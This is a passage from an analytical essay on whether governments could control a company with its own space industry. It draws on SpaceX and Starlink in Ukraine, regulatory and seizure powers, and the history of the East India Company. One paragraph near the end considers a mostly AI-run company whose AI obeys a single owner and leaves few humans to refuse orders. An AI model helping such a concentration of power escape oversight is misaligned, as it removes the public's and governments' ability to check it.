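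In September 2022 SpaceX also used its position to ask the Pentagon for money, saying that it could not pay for the service in Ukraine indefinitely and that the next twelve months would cost nearly $400 million. Musk withdrew the request in October, after CNN had reported it. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said SpaceX had restricted Ukraine's ability to control drones through Starlink. In June the Pentagon announced a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave the American government a formal say in the terms.

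Washington could then use the same leverage. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing it to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. In March he wrote that Ukraine's whole front line would collapse if he turned the system off, and then wrote that he would never do so.

European governments were slow to find alternatives to Starlink. Germany paid for terminals on OneWeb, a smaller network owned by the French company Eutelsat. By April 2025 Ukraine had fewer than a thousand OneWeb terminals and about 50,000 Starlink terminals. The European Union signed a contract in December 2024 for its own network of about 290 satellites, which it did not expect to be fully working before about 2030.

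In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX blocked Starlink terminals that Russian forces had been using without permission, and Russian units along the front lost their connections. The company had by then affected the fighting on both sides. The effects came within hours, and no government could replace the service within months. But SpaceX won no political concessions for itself, only payment, and Musk said he would have obeyed the president on the most sensitive decision.

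### How a government could take control

SpaceX cannot launch without a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After a Starship mishap, the FAA can ground the rocket until it has approved and checked the company's corrective actions. The Federal Communications Commission controls the company's use of radio frequencies in the United States, and regulators elsewhere decide whether it can sell Starlink in their countries. The Outer Space Treaty also gives the US government a reason to supervise the company, because it makes the United States responsible for what American firms do in space.

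Other governments have some leverage too. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian assets over a dispute with X, which SpaceX did not then own. Starlink at first refused to block X in Brazil, but gave in within days. SpaceX warns investors that any country might do something similar, and that some foreign governments have openly discussed using anti-satellite weapons against Starlink.

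A government could also take over the company's sites. American law lets the president close or take control of radio stations during a war or the threat of one, with compensation to the owner. President Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before. But when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without such a law, the Supreme Court made him return them after about eight weeks. A president would have a much stronger case in court with Congress's support.

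The US government could easily take physical control of SpaceX at present. The company's launch pads, factories and control rooms are in a few American states, and police could occupy them in a day. Starlink satellites last about five years, so the network would gradually disappear if the company could not launch replacements.

A government may still choose not to use its power over a company it depends on. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts. Musk took this back within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. Davidson's company would try to create this kind of reliance on purpose.

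### The East India Company

A company has outgrown its government's control before. Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Later charters let it keep soldiers and forts and make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest regions of India. By the early 1800s it had an army of around 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

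The British state took control in steps, starting when the company ran out of money. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law that began to regulate its rule in India. In 1784 a second law gave a government board power over the company's political decisions. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813, except for tea, and ended its remaining trade in 1833. After the rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territory and army.

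The company had conquered far more than its government ever planned, but it still depended on loans from London, the protection of the Royal Navy, and charters that Parliament had to renew. Its directors and shareholders lived in England. Many members of Parliament owned its stock, which helps explain why the government needed 85 years to take control. Most of the company's officials and soldiers accepted a new employer, so the Crown could inherit a working administration.

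### A company that no longer needs supplies

A company whose machines in space could make all their own parts would escape most of these controls. A launch licence matters only if the government can punish the holder for ignoring it. SpaceX is already trying to reduce its dependence on outside chip suppliers through Terafab, a planned factory. The long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year, though SpaceX warns that the project may fail.

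A government could still arrest the company's owner and managers, freeze its money, and seize the stations that send instructions to its machines. Whether this worked would depend on who held the control codes. The East India Company's soldiers and clerks could switch to working for the British government in 1858, but AI designed to obey one person might not. A company run mostly by AI would also have few employees who could refuse an order or warn the government.

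A company with no territory would be harder for rival states to deter than a country, because it would have no cities to threaten. Rivals would probably threaten its home country instead and demand that it restrain the company. The home government would then risk war over an industry it did not control, which would give it a strong reason to step in early. The company would have no nuclear weapons of its own, and its first bases would be as fragile as any state's.

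Like a rival state, the home government might have ten years to act if the industry doubled every year, but only ten months if it doubled every month. The Pentagon announced its contract for Starlink in Ukraine about nine months after SpaceX requested payment, and Parliament set up a board that could overrule the East India Company eleven years after passing its first law on the company.

A company and its government might also pursue the lead together. In early 2025 Musk ran a cost-cutting drive inside the American government while he was head of SpaceX. A company with its government's backing would not have to escape the government's control, and the government would have little reason to stop it. Other states would then face both the company's space industry and the government's nuclear missiles.
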